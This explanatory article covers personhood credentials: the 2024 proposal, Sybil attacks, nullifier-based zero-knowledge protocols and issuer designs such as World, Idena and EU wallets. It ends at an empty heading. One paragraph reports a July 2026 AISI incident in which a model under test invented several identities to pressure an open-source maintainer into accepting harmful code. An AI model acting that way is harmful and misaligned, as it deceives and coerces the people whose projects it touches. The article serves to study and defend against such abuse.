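# Personhood credentials: proving that an online user is a real person without revealing who

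## The 2024 proposal and the problem it addresses

A personhood credential is a digital credential certifying that its holder is a real person who has not received one from the same issuer before. The issuer may be a government, a company or a nonprofit, for example. The holder can present the credential to a website or app (the service provider) to prove that an account belongs to a real person, without revealing a name, birth date or document number.

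*Personhood credentials* (Adler, Hitzig and colleagues, August 2024) proposed such credentials as a defence against fake accounts run by AI. Its 32 authors include researchers at OpenAI, Microsoft, Harvard, MIT and Oxford, and others at digital-identity firms, nonprofits and a cryptocurrency investor. They disagreed about what evidence an issuer should accept at enrolment (government IDs, biometrics or other people's vouching) and about whether a scheme should be open to the whole world. They endorse no particular system, and explicitly say that this includes World, the iris-scanning project formerly named Worldcoin, whose developer shares a co-founder with OpenAI.

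Cryptographers have worked on anonymous credentials since the 1980s, and blockchain communities later built "proof of personhood" systems, which try to give each human exactly one identity, often to distribute votes or a currency. Adler and colleagues set a weaker uniqueness requirement, limiting each person to one credential per issuer but allowing many issuers. They also require that nobody be able to connect a holder's activity across services. *Clear Human Web* (Porcelli, October 2026) plans something similar built on the European Union's digital identity wallets. It still lists personhood credentials as a concept without a deployment, although related systems such as World do enrol people.

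Adler and colleagues feared that AI-run accounts might overwhelm online services, and that the services might then respond by demanding everyone's legal identity. They pointed to China, where two government bodies had recently proposed a national system to tie online activity to legal identities. On their argument, a personhood credential should be compared with the ID check that might otherwise take its place, not with the open internet of the past, which they expected AI to end anyway.

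### Sockpuppets and Sybil attacks

A sockpuppet is an account that poses as a person who does not exist. One sockpuppet can run a romance scam or praise a restaurant. Many can be used together in what computer scientists call a Sybil attack, in which one party gains influence over a system by posing as many people. Polls, product ratings, online auctions and public consultations are vulnerable because they treat each account or submission as one person. Porcelli cites Douceur's standard theoretical result that Sybil attacks are always possible unless a central authority certifies identities.

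The best-known American case is the Federal Communications Commission's 2017 consultation on repealing net neutrality, the rules that barred internet providers from blocking or slowing websites. It drew more than 22 million comments. Nearly 18 million were fake, according to a New York Attorney General investigation reported by Arbel (2021). Adler and colleagues imprecisely call all of these "bot-generated". Roughly 8.5 million came from a covert campaign by the largest broadband companies, and one college student in California apparently submitted about 7.7 million, according to The Daily Beast's *The FCC Got 22 Million Comments on Net Neutrality*. Many of the fake comments carried the names of real people.

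The student's comments were a plain Sybil attack, and a rule of one comment per credential would have reduced them to one. The rule would have worked less directly against the industry campaign. It would not have checked whose name was on a comment, but the companies would have needed a willing credential holder for each one, and a rich sponsor can recruit many.

All of this happened with software far cruder than today's AI. Adler and colleagues argue that such operations were held back by the labour they required, since people had to write the posts and run the accounts. There is evidence that human-run operations often achieved little. In *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy*, Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2025) note that in the Russian Internet Research Agency's 2016 campaign on Twitter, one percent of users saw 70% of the content, and researchers could detect no effect on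 opinions or turnout. They attribute this to the limits of human operators, which AI could remove. It is also a reason not to measure influence by counting fake accounts.

### Two trends in AI

Adler and colleagues base their forecast on two trends, which they call indistinguishability and scalability. Indistinguishability means that AI systems write as if they had human experiences, generate faces and voices of people who do not exist, and act on the web much as a person would. Scalability means that doing all this keeps getting cheaper, and that anyone can download capable models and run them without their developers' monitoring.

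*Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2026) reports a direct test of the conversational part of the claim. Each participant exchanged text messages with a person and an AI system at the same time for five minutes, then chose which one was the person. Participants chose OpenAI's GPT-4.5 in 73% of its games, far more often than they chose the actual person. They chose Meta's LLaMa-3.1-405B in 56% of its games and ELIZA in 23%. ELIZA is a rule-based chatbot from the 1960s, which the researchers included to check that participants could spot a weak impostor.

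The 73% depended on a prompt that told GPT-4.5 to play an introverted young person who knows internet culture and uses slang. Without that persona, the figure fell to 36%. This weakens the result as evidence of machine intelligence, but hardly weakens it as a warning about sockpuppets, since anyone running them would routinely write a persona prompt. In a repeat with longer, fifteen-minute conversations, participants still took GPT-5 for the human 59% of the time. Those who knew about language models or often used chatbots did no better. The study doesn't show whether a model could keep passing as human over weeks of acquaintance, or with people who share a workplace or a town. Its models are also well behind those of late 2026.

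The evidence on human-like action is more mixed. In *Broken Gates*, Ousat, Turkmen and colleagues (2026) tried seven commercial solving services and eight AI browser agents on the tests that websites use to keep programs out. The services, some of which appear to rely on human workers, passed nearly all the puzzle CAPTCHAs they accepted, for half a cent or less apiece. Their success rate averaged only 23% on Google's reCAPTCHA v3, which scores the visitor's browser and behaviour in the background instead of setting a puzzle. Some of the AI agents passed several kinds of test, some failed the harder image puzzles, and one declined to attempt the logins.

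In 2024 Adler and colleagues also described a speculative scenario in which AI agents create personas to infiltrate the volunteer communities behind open-source software. In July 2026 a model under test invented several identities to pressure the maintainer of a real open-source project into accepting harmful code, according to the *Incident Report* from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI). The maintainer refused. The test ran with open internet access and some safeguards switched off.

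Schroeder and colleagues project that a single operator could run thousands of AI personas, each with its own memory, tone and posting rhythm. Older detection methods look for accounts that behave suspiciously alike, which these personas would not. Researchers at the University of Cambridge track the market in text-message verifications for fake profiles. Over twelve months, they found that a verification for use in the United States or Britain cost almost as little as one for Russia. The throwaway phone numbers typically sell for less than 30 US cents, according to The Star's *Key barrier to online fraud can be bypassed for pennies, say researchers* (2025).

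Nobody has a good count of how many AI-run accounts there are. Automated traffic made up more than 53% of web traffic in 2025, according to a figure Porcelli cites, but that includes search crawlers and other harmless programs, and it counts requests, not accounts. Porcelli also cites Meta's estimate that about 10% of its monthly active users are duplicate accounts and about 4% are false ones, with no indication of how many of those are run by AI. Adler and colleagues complain that no standard method exists and ask governments and platforms to develop one. The case for urgency is therefore strong on what AI can do and what accounts cost, but much weaker on how far deception has already spread.

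### Why existing defences fall short

Services already have ways to deter fake accounts. Adler and colleagues sort them into five kinds and find each insufficient on its own. They present personhood credentials as an addition to these methods.

Behavioural tests, such as CAPTCHAs and software that looks for unusual browsing, depend on differences between what people and programs do online. The 2024 proposal predicts that these differences will disappear. Ousat and colleagues doubt that tests can survive by dropping the puzzle, despite agents' low pass rate on reCAPTCHA v3, which has none. A test without a puzzle has to rely on signals that any ordinary user can supply, and an attacker can acquire the same signals. In their experiments, agents that had failed began to pass once they had these signals, with no change to the underlying model.

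Charging for accounts makes it more expensive to run many of them, which Elon Musk gave as one reason for a paid subscription on Twitter, now X. But profitable scammers can easily afford a fee that can shut out poor users. Some services only check that the user holds a valid credit card, without charging it, but people can get around this check with virtual cards.

Detectors of AI-generated content make mistakes, adversaries can alter the output, and with some open-source models a user can simply delete the code that adds the watermark (a hidden signal that marks the output as machine-made). The proposal's more interesting objection, which would hold even if detectors were perfect, is that many AI-run accounts could write nothing and only repost what real people have written, choosing whatever suits an agenda. Analyzing the text or images would not reveal this deception, because real people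 made every post and only the apparent number of people who independently chose to share it is false.

Checks of identity documents and faces do try to verify the person, but according to the 2024 proposal they have two problems. First, they collect far more information than the service needs. It only needs to know that the user is a real person, but it also learns who the user is and must then protect a store of sensitive documents. Second, the checks are becoming less effective, because AI tools can produce a realistic selfie of someone holding a driver's licence, and fraudsters can buy photographs of real people holding their passports.

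The remaining options are phone numbers, email addresses and hardware security keys. One person can get many of these, so a new one is weak evidence of a new person. Some also make it easier to track users from site to site. The Cambridge price data support the criticism that they are not scarce enough. Fake verifications are expensive in Japan and Australia, which the University of Cambridge attributes to the cost of SIM cards and to rules that require photo ID. This also supports the proposal's larger argument, since fakes cost more where a number is tied more closely to a person. But those rules make numbers scarce by identifying the customer, which a personhood credential is meant to avoid.

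### Three uses and their limits

The simplest use is to limit how many accounts each credential can verify. A social network could set the limit at one or three, then label or promote verified accounts or let users filter out the others. The exact limit matters less than having one. It would not remove AI-written posts or openly automated accounts, many of which are harmless, but it would stop one operator from posing as a thousand verified people who agree with each other. Services could apply the same limit to anything they want to give out once per person, such as a free trial, and it could slow down ticket scalpers.

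A second purpose is to make bans harder to evade. Today a user whom a service suspends for abuse can often return within minutes from a new IP address with a new email account. If registration requires a personhood credential, the service can recognise that the credential has been used there before and refuse it, without knowing whose it is. The paper admits that someone who broke a rule by accident would also have no way back in, so it calls for services to make their rules easy to find and understand beforehand.

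Credentials could also vouch for AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on a user's behalf. On a marketplace where agents haggle for their owners, a fraudster might deploy agents that admit to being AI but falsely claim to have an owner. Or one buyer might send several agents with very low offers to persuade a seller that the goods are worth little. Linking an agent to a personhood credential would show that a real person is behind it, and the service could see when several agents share a credential. Adler and colleagues expect the practice to spread even if it is voluntary, because people with honest agents would have good reason to verify them, and unverified agents would then look suspicious. They also note that a credential does not reveal who the owner is, so someone harmed by an agent could get it suspended but could not use the credential to find someone to sue. They think that identifying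 the owner will probably require a fuller system for tracing agents to the people behind them.

The same anonymity limits a credential's usefulness against impersonation, in which a user poses as a particular person rather than an invented one, as with a sockpuppet. Because a personhood credential carries no name, a service cannot use it to check that a user who uploads a celebrity's face is that celebrity. The service can forbid impersonation and suspend an offender's credential, which may deter others, but the suspension comes only after the impersonation has happened.

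The most serious concession is that a verified account proves only that a person enrolled with an issuer and used the credential to sign up, not that a person is typing now. Adler and colleagues acknowledge that someone could hand a verified dating profile to an AI agent and direct it to deceive lonely users. A site that forbids this would have trouble detecting it, apart from clues such as activity at all hours. They also expect that if a site let one credential verify any number of accounts, people would verify accounts in bulk and pass them on to machines. Porcelli accepts the same limit as a design principle. A program may act within its owner's quota, and a machine may still have produced a page that a person vouches for.

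They reply that the cap still holds. The catfisher has one profile instead of what might have been hundreds, and the propagandist has no extra accounts to amplify the message. That is a good answer for harms that depend on numbers, such as a flooded consultation or a manufactured trend, but a weaker one for a patient fraud against a single victim, which may need only one convincing account. It also assumes that deceivers can use only their own credentials. Schroeder and colleagues, who count stronger proof of identity among the most promising defences, warn that attackers can hijack verified accounts.

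## How a credential proves a person without naming them

A service that knows everyone's name can easily limit each person to one account. Personhood credentials have to enforce the same limit without names, and Adler and colleagues set two requirements for this.

The credential limit, one per person from each issuer, has two parts:

- At enrolment, the issuer needs an effective check that the applicant doesn't already hold one of its credentials.
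- After that, credentials must expire, or holders must re-authenticate from time to time by showing that they are still the person who enrolled. Otherwise a stolen or sold credential would work indefinitely.

Unlinkable pseudonymity means that a user has a separate pseudonym at each service and that nobody can connect them. It has three parts:

- The issuer stores as little as it can about who holds which credential.
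- A service learns only that the user holds a valid credential and, if the user agrees, that the credential is new to that service.
- By default, the issuer does not learn when or where anyone uses a credential, and a service does not learn about its use elsewhere. This must hold even if issuers and services pool their records.

The condition about pooled records matters most when the issuer is a government, which may be able to force services to hand over their records. A promise not to compare records would then offer little protection, so the records themselves must not make it possible to identify anyone by comparing them.

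The cryptography goes back to David Chaum, who in the 1980s designed digital payments and credentials that nobody could trace to the person using them. *A Cryptographic Framework for Proof of Personhood* (Choudhuri, Garg and colleagues, 2026) formally defines Sybil-resistance, authenticated personhood and unlinkability across contexts. It does this with "ideal functionalities", which are imaginary referees that follow the rules perfectly and reveal only what the rules allow. A real protocol is secure if an attacker can do no more against it than against the referee. The framework relies on trusted authorities to attest that each person is unique, so its guarantees don't help if someone fools one of them at enrolment.

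### Alice joins two sites

Adler and colleagues sketch one protocol that would meet the requirements. Suppose Alice wants accounts at two sites, A and B.

1. Alice's phone picks a long random number s, her secret key, and computes a public key P from it. This is easy, but getting from P back to s should be infeasible.
2. The issuer checks that Alice is a real person who hasn't enrolled before, and adds P to its list of valid keys. It never sees s.
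3. To join site A, the phone computes a nullifier, H(s, A). H is a hash function, a public recipe that turns any input into a random-looking number. The same input always gives the same number, and nobody can practically run the recipe backwards.
4. The phone sends A the nullifier with a zero-knowledge proof of one statement: "I know a secret key that matches some public key on the list, and I computed this nullifier from that key and A's name."
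5. Site A checks the proof. If it has no record of the nullifier, it opens an account and stores the number.
6. At site B the phone repeats the process with H(s, B), which looks unrelated to H(s, A).

A single proof has to cover both halves of the statement in step 4. If Alice proved only that her key was on the list, she could make up a new nullifier each time and open as many accounts as she liked.

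A phone can prove that it holds a secret number s without revealing any of it. In a common kind of key, the public key is P = g^s, where g is fixed and public, and the number system makes it infeasible to find s from P. The phone picks a random number r and sends R = g^r. The site replies with a random challenge c, and the phone answers z = r + cs. The site then checks that g^z = R × P^c. Someone who doesn't know s could prepare a correct answer to one challenge guessed in advance, but not to a challenge they can't predict. The site learns nothing about s from z, because the random r masks it.

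To prove that s matches some key on a list without revealing which, Alice runs the exchange for every key at once. The site sends a single challenge, which she may split among the keys however she likes as long as the parts add up to it. She chooses the parts for other people's keys in advance, which lets her fake those answers. The challenge then determines the part for her own key, and she needs s to answer it. The site sees a correct answer for every key and can't tell which one was real.

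This would be slow with millions of keys, so a large system would use general-purpose methods that produce short proofs. These methods are already fairly practical. In *BioBind*, Wang, Wu and Zhang (2026) built a prototype that took a median of about two seconds to produce a proof that also shows a fresh face capture matches the enrolled one.

After Alice has joined both sites, the records look like this:

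| Party | What it has | What it cannot work out |
|---|---|---|
| Issuer | Alice's enrolment evidence and, if it keeps the link, her public key P | Whether or where she has used the credential |
| Site A | H(s, A) and her activity on A | Her name, her public key or her account on B |
| Site B | H(s, B) and her activity on B | Her name, her public key or her account on A |
| All three together | All of the above | Which nullifiers belong to Alice, since only s connects them |

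If Alice tries to open a second account at A, her phone can only produce the same nullifier, and A refuses it. If A bans her, it puts the nullifier on a blocklist and refuses it in future. B has no way of knowing about the ban, so a scammer banned from one site can still open an account at another.

A site that allows three accounts per person could accept H(s, A, 1), H(s, A, 2) and H(s, A, 3). The site couldn't link the three accounts, which protects privacy, but a person banned from one could keep using the other two. Thomas, Kempinski and colleagues (2025) address this problem with "cryptographic personas". Users can post under as many unlinkable personas as they like within a community, and if they break its rules, the service can revoke their ability to post anonymously.

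Porcelli proposes a different mechanism that gives up bans for more privacy. The issuer hands out a limited number of tokens using Chaum's blind signatures, which work roughly like signing a sheet through a sealed envelope lined with carbon paper. The signature is genuine, but the signer never sees the sheet and can't recognise it later. Alice's browser uses one token per visit. Site A learns that a person vouches for the visitor, but it can't tell whether the same person came yesterday, so it can't ban anyone permanently.

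A simpler design might skip the secret key and use H(ID number, site) as the nullifier. This would stop second accounts just as well, but it would not protect privacy. The issuer knows everyone's ID number, and H and the site's name are public, so the issuer could compute H(ID number, A) for each person and look for matches in A's records. Outsiders could do the same, because a hash protects only inputs that are hard to guess, and an ordinary computer can try all billion nine-digit numbers in minutes. BioBind avoids this problem by giving the enrolment station only a hash of a secret that the holder chose, so the station cannot compute the nullifiers.

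One way to prevent an issuer from recomputing the nullifiers alone is to mix in a key that no single party holds. *Proof-of-Uniqueness* (Vozda, Peresini and colleagues, 2026) does this with a threshold oblivious pseudorandom function, in which several servers each hold a share of a key and together compute a result without seeing the input. The issuer could still recompute the nullifiers if enough of the servers helped it.

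None of this hides Alice from ordinary tracking. Her IP address and browser configuration may be the same at both sites, and the sites can use them to link her activity. Adler and colleagues say credentials don't solve this, though they might help where sites currently track people by email address or phone number. Porcelli finds that only Tor, a network that relays traffic to hide its origin, solves the IP address problem. Timing can also identify people. For example, if the issuer records when it issued each credential, it may be able to work out which credential belongs to whom.

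### Lost keys and expiry

If the issuer follows the storage rule, then when Alice enrols with a state ID, it records that her ID number has received a credential but not which public key it added. It can still turn her away if she applies again.

Suppose she then loses her phone. The issuer knows that she had a credential, but not which key on its list to cancel. If it refuses to replace the credential, she loses access to every service that requires one. If it does replace it, the old key still works, and anyone who pretends to have lost a phone can collect a second credential.

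Adler and colleagues list partial solutions, such as backup codes, hardware tokens and security questions whose answers don't identify anyone. *LinkDID* (2023) describes a scheme intended to combine key recovery with Sybil-resistance. An issuer might also accept an imperfect process and keep validity periods short, so that Alice only has to wait for the next renewal. She could get a credential from another issuer in the meantime.

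The issuer could instead record that P belongs to Alice. With secret-based nullifiers, the loss of privacy is limited, because P alone doesn't reveal where she has accounts. Adler and colleagues suggest that, at least in a system with a single issuer, the practical benefits of keeping this link may outweigh that loss.

Even cancelling the right key doesn't fully restore the limit. A new secret key gives Alice new nullifiers, so site A treats her as a new user. She may still have her old account there, and if A had banned her, the ban no longer works. Each replacement could let her open one more account at every site. An issuer has to make cancellation easy enough that stealing credentials isn't worthwhile, but replacement hard enough that people don't use it to get extra accounts. Slowing down replacements would discourage this abuse, but people who really have lost their phones would have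 to wait longer.

The same problem recurs each time a credential expires. Renewing with a new secret key ends any bans tied to the old credential, while keeping the same key preserves the bans but also lets a thief who copied it keep access. Porcelli's limit on visitors applies only within one validity period. A site can prevent old accounts from piling up by making them verify again each period, but that doesn't restore the bans. Frequent renewal also gives dishonest sites a pretext to collect government IDs. Adler and colleagues warn that a site might trick users into uploading one, supposedly to re-authenticate a credential.

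### Several issuers and the price of a fake crowd

A single issuer that gave everyone in the world one credential would set the tightest limit. Adler and colleagues reject this because people who distrusted the issuer or objected to its method would have to accept it anyway or go without a credential. They also reject unlimited credentials, which would be private but wouldn't limit anything. They propose several issuers, each giving a person only one credential. People can then choose between, for example, an iris scan, a state ID or vouching by acquaintances, and nobody can collect very many credentials.

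Accepting credentials from several issuers loosens a site's limit on accounts per person. If a site accepts m issuers and allows a_i accounts per credential from issuer i, one person can open at most a_1 + a_2 + ... + a_m accounts. With three issuers and one account per credential, the limit is three, so someone who wants 10,000 fake accounts needs at least 3,334 cooperating people. With ten issuers and one account per credential, 1,000 people would be enough. With three issuers and three accounts per credential, it would take 1,112.

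These are minimums, because not everyone will have enrolled with every issuer. Sites can also choose issuers whose eligibility rules don't overlap, such as two states that each enrol only their own residents. Issuers that rely on the same ID card could privately check whether a card had already been used to get a credential from one of the others. But some people will have picked one issuer to avoid dealing with another, and Adler and colleagues leave open when such checks would be appropriate.

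The attacker can recruit 3,334 people by paying them, without fooling anyone, so the protection depends on what people charge to lend a credential. At one account per credential, 10,000 accounts require 10,000 loans, however many issuers there are. If each loan cost 5 dollars (an invented figure), the total would be 50,000 dollars, compared with less than 3,000 dollars for throwaway phone numbers at under 30 cents each. If people would lend a credential for a few cents, it would offer no better protection than a phone number.

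Adler and colleagues expect limits on credentials per person to raise the price of buying one, because fewer are available and a person with only one gives up a lot by selling it. This argument is much weaker for lending. Someone who has no interest in site A can use their own phone to verify a stranger's account there without handing over the secret key. They lose nothing by it, because the protections for honest users also stop a ban at A from following them to other sites. Having several issuers makes lending easier still, since it leaves people with spare credentials. In Idena, an early proof-of-personhood system, organisers paid participants for outright access to their secret keys, according to *The Silent Strings of Proof of Personhood* (2024).

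A service could require a fresh biometric check each time someone uses a credential, as BioBind does. A buyer could then no longer use the credential without its original owner, but an owner willing to lend it could still take the check for the borrower.

### Whether AI can break the cryptography

In 2024 Adler and colleagues based their proposal on the belief that AI could not pass as a person offline or get around state-of-the-art cryptography. They explained that cryptography relies on mathematical problems that neither people nor AI systems had a known way to solve efficiently.

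The second belief is no longer a safe general rule. On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI jointly announced that each had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography used on the internet. Their researchers found them independently while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses are in the mathematics itself, not in faulty software. The companies said that the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public and did not affect the post-quantum standards of NIST, the US standards agency. Those standards are newer algorithms that rely on different mathematics and are meant to withstand quantum computers.

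The statement names no algorithms and doesn't mention personhood credentials, so nobody outside the small group with access to the findings can say whether they affect any particular credential. Matthew Prince of the internet company Cloudflare, who said he had been briefed, did tell people to assume that anything using RSA or elliptic curves was affected (quoted by Tsai, 2026, in *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*). These are the two main families of public-key cryptography in use, and the keys in the example above would normally be elliptic-curve keys. The cryptographer Filippo Valsorda inferred from the US National Security Agency's advice that common 256-bit elliptic curves were probably broken or much weaker than believed. Hurst (2026), in *Why the NSA wants you to hurry*, is less sure, because the agency had already preferred larger keys in earlier guidance and its list would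 look the same with or without a new attack.

For personhood credentials, it matters a great deal whether a weakness allows forging or unmasking. To forge, an attacker might imitate the issuer's signature, prove a false statement, or work out an enrolled person's secret key. If the issuer accepts passports with signed chips, forging the passport signature might be enough. Any of these could destroy the credential limit and let any number of AI-run accounts pass as verified people. The damage would be serious, but the issuer could stop it by changing algorithms and issuing new credentials.

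To unmask Alice, an attacker has to connect her nullifiers to her. If P = g^s and the attacker finds a way to compute s from P, they can do this for each key on the issuer's list, compute the matching nullifier for every site, and compare the results with the sites' records. This would link accounts across sites even if the issuer had stored no names. If, to help with recovery, the issuer had recorded which key was Alice's, the attacker would have her name too. Switching algorithms afterwards wouldn't protect nullifiers that sites had already stored.

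Some designs would be vulnerable to only one of the two attacks. If P is a hash of s, as in BioBind, a weakness in elliptic curves doesn't reveal s. But many short zero-knowledge proofs depend on elliptic curves, so an attacker might still be able to forge them. With several widely used types, old proofs would still hide their secrets. The zk-STARK, another type that Adler and colleagues mention, relies on hash functions instead.

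Moving to safer algorithms may also be harder for credentials than for most of the internet, because NIST's post-quantum standards cover key exchange and ordinary signatures but not blind signatures or zero-knowledge proofs of membership in a list. Newer algorithms can have weaknesses too. Earlier in 2026, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses* reported that researchers using its Claude Mythos Preview model had significantly weakened HAWK, a signature scheme designed to resist quantum computers, though no production system was affected.

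## How issuers check that each person enrols only once

A nullifier stops Alice from using one credential twice at a site, but it can't show whether she holds two. The issuer has to stop her from enrolling twice, so it needs a root of trust, meaning evidence that she is a real person it has not enrolled before. World takes that evidence from her iris. Idena, a blockchain network, takes it from puzzles that everyone solves at the same moment. Porcelli's Clear Human Web would take it from a government's digital ID. PACT, a browser project that Mozilla and Cloudflare announced in June 2026, would rely on accounts she already has.

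| | World | Idena | Clear Human Web | PACT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What the user submits | Photographs of face and eyes | Answers to timed puzzles | A state-issued digital ID | Proof of an account, subscription or phone number |
| How it catches duplicates | Compares the iris with every enrolled iris | Everyone takes the test at once | The state issues one ID per person | It doesn't look for them |
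| What the issuer learns | An iris code, split among several operators | A public account address | That a particular ID asked for tokens, and when | Little beyond what it knows about its customer |
| One credential per person? | Yes, apart from matching errors | In theory, but organisers controlled many accounts | Not until wallets limit pseudonyms | No |
| Unlinkable pseudonyms? | Yes, by design | No | Visits are unlinkable, but sites get no lasting pseudonym | Not with the current draft's nullifier |
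| Reach | About 18 million people | Running since 2019 | A proposal | Draft standards |

### Iris scans

World enrols people with the Orb, a camera about the size of a football. According to the *Biometric Data Retention Policy* (2026) of Tools for Humanity, which develops World, the Orb photographs the person's face and eyes and computes an iris code, a string of bits that describes the pattern of the iris. It sends a signed and encrypted copy of the data to the person's phone, then deletes its own copy.

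World then compares the new code with those of everyone already enrolled. Two scans of the same eye never produce exactly the same bits, so World treats two codes as the same person's if a small enough share of their bits differ. The more people are enrolled, the more accurate this comparison must be. If the chance of wrongly matching two strangers is p, a newcomer's chance of falsely matching one of N enrolled people is roughly N × p. With 18 million enrolled, keeping that chance below 1% requires p to be below about one in 1.8 billion. A face matcher that confused one pair of strangers in 1,000 would produce about 18,000 false matches for every newcomer.

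This check requires keeping something on file about every holder. Tools for Humanity tells users in its policy that they alone have a copy of their personal data, but it also describes a system that protects fragments of the iris codes of all Orb-verified holders. A simple way to create such fragments is to split a number x by picking a random number r, then storing r on one computer and x − r on another. Each computer holds what looks like a random number, and recovering x requires both. With more elaborate versions of this method, the computers can work out how far two iris codes differ without any of them having access to either code.

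The engineering company Nethermind and groups at three universities run these computers, according to Biometric Update's *World, Trust Stamp each unveil biometric MPC partnerships*. Tools for Humanity and the World Foundation don't run any of them. An outside audit, Least Authority's *World* (2024), examined a version that used three computers. Wang and colleagues point out that World's published protocol assumes that the operators follow the rules and that most of them don't collude. With three operators, two could break the guarantee by pooling their fragments.

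Even perfect matching can miss a duplicate if someone starts two enrolments at once, because both searches can run before either code is in the database. Wang and colleagues reproduced this failure on a model of another research system, but could not tell from the sources they inspected whether World prevents it. They also tested a face-based check, and people who changed their appearance got past it in 1.8% of attempts to enrol again. That figure doesn't carry over to irises, but it shows why an issuer has to limit attempts. At that rate, someone with unlimited independent tries would need about 56 on average to succeed.

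When a holder signs up to a site, the site receives a zero-knowledge proof and a nullifier. World's software, documented in docs.rs' *world id primitives*, derives the nullifier from the user, the site and the action, such as opening an account. As documented, World therefore meets both of the 2024 proposal's requirements. Since April 2026, holders have also been able to recover a lost World ID and use it on several devices, as Mobile ID World's *World Ships World ID 4.0 App With Zoom, DocuSign Integrations* describes.

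World ID users can take a selfie or submit a government ID instead of having their irises scanned, and each company chooses which level of verification it requires, according to Axios' *Sam Altman's "proof of human" company pushes into mainstream services* (2026). These options also complicate the count of users. In April 2025 World claimed 26.1 million World IDs, but only 12.35 million of them belonged to verified people, according to Protos' *Over half of World ID holders haven’t scanned their eyeballs*. World had reported about 6 million sign-ups in July 2024, and by April 2026 its own count had reached 17.9 million, with roughly 1.1 million in North America.

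World now sells to employers and financial firms too. Abrams (2026) reported in *World launches World ID suite for banks* that in October 2026 it launched a package for banks that includes a tool for delegating a person's proofs to an AI agent, but did not name a bank that uses it. The package also includes a badge for Zoom calls. A participant gets the badge only if their face matches across the Orb's photograph, a new selfie and the video feed. Torpey (2026) found in *Your Boss May Soon Want to Scan Your Eyes* that some of the first firms to try it, or their crypto arms, had bought World's cryptocurrency, so their interest is weak evidence of wider demand.

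The badge lasts 24 hours by default, and an employer can extend that to 30 days. For most of that time, it shows only that a check on this account was passed earlier by someone who may not be the person now on screen. It also ties a face to an Orb photograph, which has no name attached. Roberts (2026), in *Banking on World's 'proof of humanity'*, therefore overstates what the badge shows by reporting that it signals participants are who they claim to be.

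World's current selfie check, Face Auth, compares images on the holder's phone. Wang and colleagues describe a newer draft design that would send the images to an enclave, a sealed part of a remote server meant to keep even its operator from looking inside. The enclave would confirm the match, and the phone would then prove to the site that this confirmation belonged to a valid credential. Sites could more easily demand a fresh face check, but holders would have to trust the enclave with images that Face Auth keeps on their phones.

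### Tests and vouching

Idena, which launched in August 2019, tries to count people without collecting biometrics or documents. It relies on nobody being able to be in two places at once. Offline, this could mean gathering everyone in public squares at the same hour and giving each person one token. Idena holds its gatherings online. *Who Watches the Watchmen?* (Siddarth, Ivliev and colleagues, 2020) describes its puzzles, called flips. A participant sees the same pictures in two different orders and has to choose the order that tells a sensible story. Everyone solves the flips at the same time under a tight deadline, so one person can't keep up with several accounts. Participants must return for later sessions to keep their accounts valid.

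Idena's organisers learn almost nothing about who the participants are. But each account is a public blockchain address, so someone who uses it at two services shows both the same address, which lets them link that person's activity.

The puzzles are also supposed to be too hard for software. That now looks doubtful, since Porcelli cites a program that beats people on most benchmarks of CAPTCHAs that test visual reasoning. But people caused Idena's worst trouble. In *Compressed to 0*, Ohlhaver, Nikulin and Berman (2024) traced its history up to a crisis in May 2022 and found that hidden pools of accounts had formed quickly. Some pools were cooperative, but organisers the paper calls "puppeteers" controlled most of them. At best, the puppeteers paid participants to keep proving that they were unique people, and took over their accounts.

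By May 2022, 23 entities controlled at least about 40% of Idena's accounts. Three of them held about 19% of the accounts and collected about 24% of the rewards, according to *The Silent Strings of Proof of Personhood*. A poll with one vote per account would have given those three nearly a fifth of the votes, even though a real person had passed the test for each account. Idena had kept out bots but not, in the paper's phrase, "humans acting like bots". It responded by tying rewards to coins that participants lock up in their accounts.

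Other schemes rely on people vouching for each other. To join Proof of Humanity, which runs on the Ethereum blockchain, a person posts a video of themselves and a deposit, and an existing member vouches for them. Anyone can challenge the entry as a fake or a duplicate, and a panel of jurors decides. The check depends on somebody noticing the duplicate, and the video makes the person's face public.

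BrightID has users confirm that they know each other and then analyses the resulting network. An attacker can create thousands of accounts that vouch for one another, but persuading many real people to vouch for them is harder, so the fakes tend to form a cluster with few links to everyone else. However, a real newcomer with few friends in the system can look much like a fake account. Neither scheme would have stopped Idena's organisers, because their participants were real people with real acquaintances.

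### State identity

Governments already try to register each person once, and the Clear Human Web would reuse that work. European Union law requires every member state to offer its residents a free digital identity wallet, an app that holds official credentials. One of these credentials, the person identification data (PID), must be unique within the member state, but someone with official ties to two states might get two PIDs.

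The obvious design, in which each website asks the wallet for the PID, has two problems. Sites could recognise a PID presented in the ordinary way and compare records to link visits by the same person. Websites would also have to register with the authorities before asking a wallet for credentials, and few are likely to do so just to keep out bots.

Porcelli therefore puts a single registered issuer between the wallet and the web:

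1. Alice's browser asks the issuer for a new supply of tokens.
2. The issuer asks her wallet to show the PID without any personal details, along with a pseudonym that the wallet creates for this issuer.
3. The issuer checks that the PID is genuine and that this pseudonym hasn't used up its quota, then blindly signs k tokens for her browser to spend.

The issuer can't trace the tokens, but it can recognise a person's PID when they come back for more. A state-run issuer could therefore learn who holds tokens and how often they ask for them, though not which sites they visit. The EU is rolling out a similar design for proving age, and in April 2026 the European Commission urged member states to make it available by the end of the year.

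Users can exceed the limit on tokens because the issuer counts them per pseudonym. Under the current specifications, a user can hold several pseudonyms at the same issuer, or delete one and create another. If Alice makes ten, she can get ten times the limit. She can also have more than one wallet, each with its own pseudonyms. The issuer could count by PID instead, but only because the PID is recognisable, a privacy flaw that the EU is considering fixing with single-use copies.

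The wallets also lack a way to prove that someone holds a PID while revealing nothing else. The leading method takes under a second on a phone, but its published version discloses at least one attribute, and the EU's reference wallet app doesn't enable it. If the proof revealed nothing else about the holder, an issuer would have no way to count her tokens. Porcelli's long-term solution is to compute a pseudonym for each site from the PID inside the proof, which would restore the limit and let sites ban people. The Commission has discussed pseudonyms limited to a fixed number per person as a defence against troll farms. The wallet's designers consider such pseudonyms necessary in the long run, but no wallet release includes them.

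As of 5 December 2026, this part of the plan could not yet start. Member states have until the end of the month to provide wallets, and the rules for registering services that use them apply from 24 December. Outside Europe, British Columbia already offers a digital Person Credential based on its provincial ID card. The credential contains the holder's name and birth date, so it is closer to a digital identity card than to a personhood credential, but an issuer could use it as a root of trust.

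### Existing accounts

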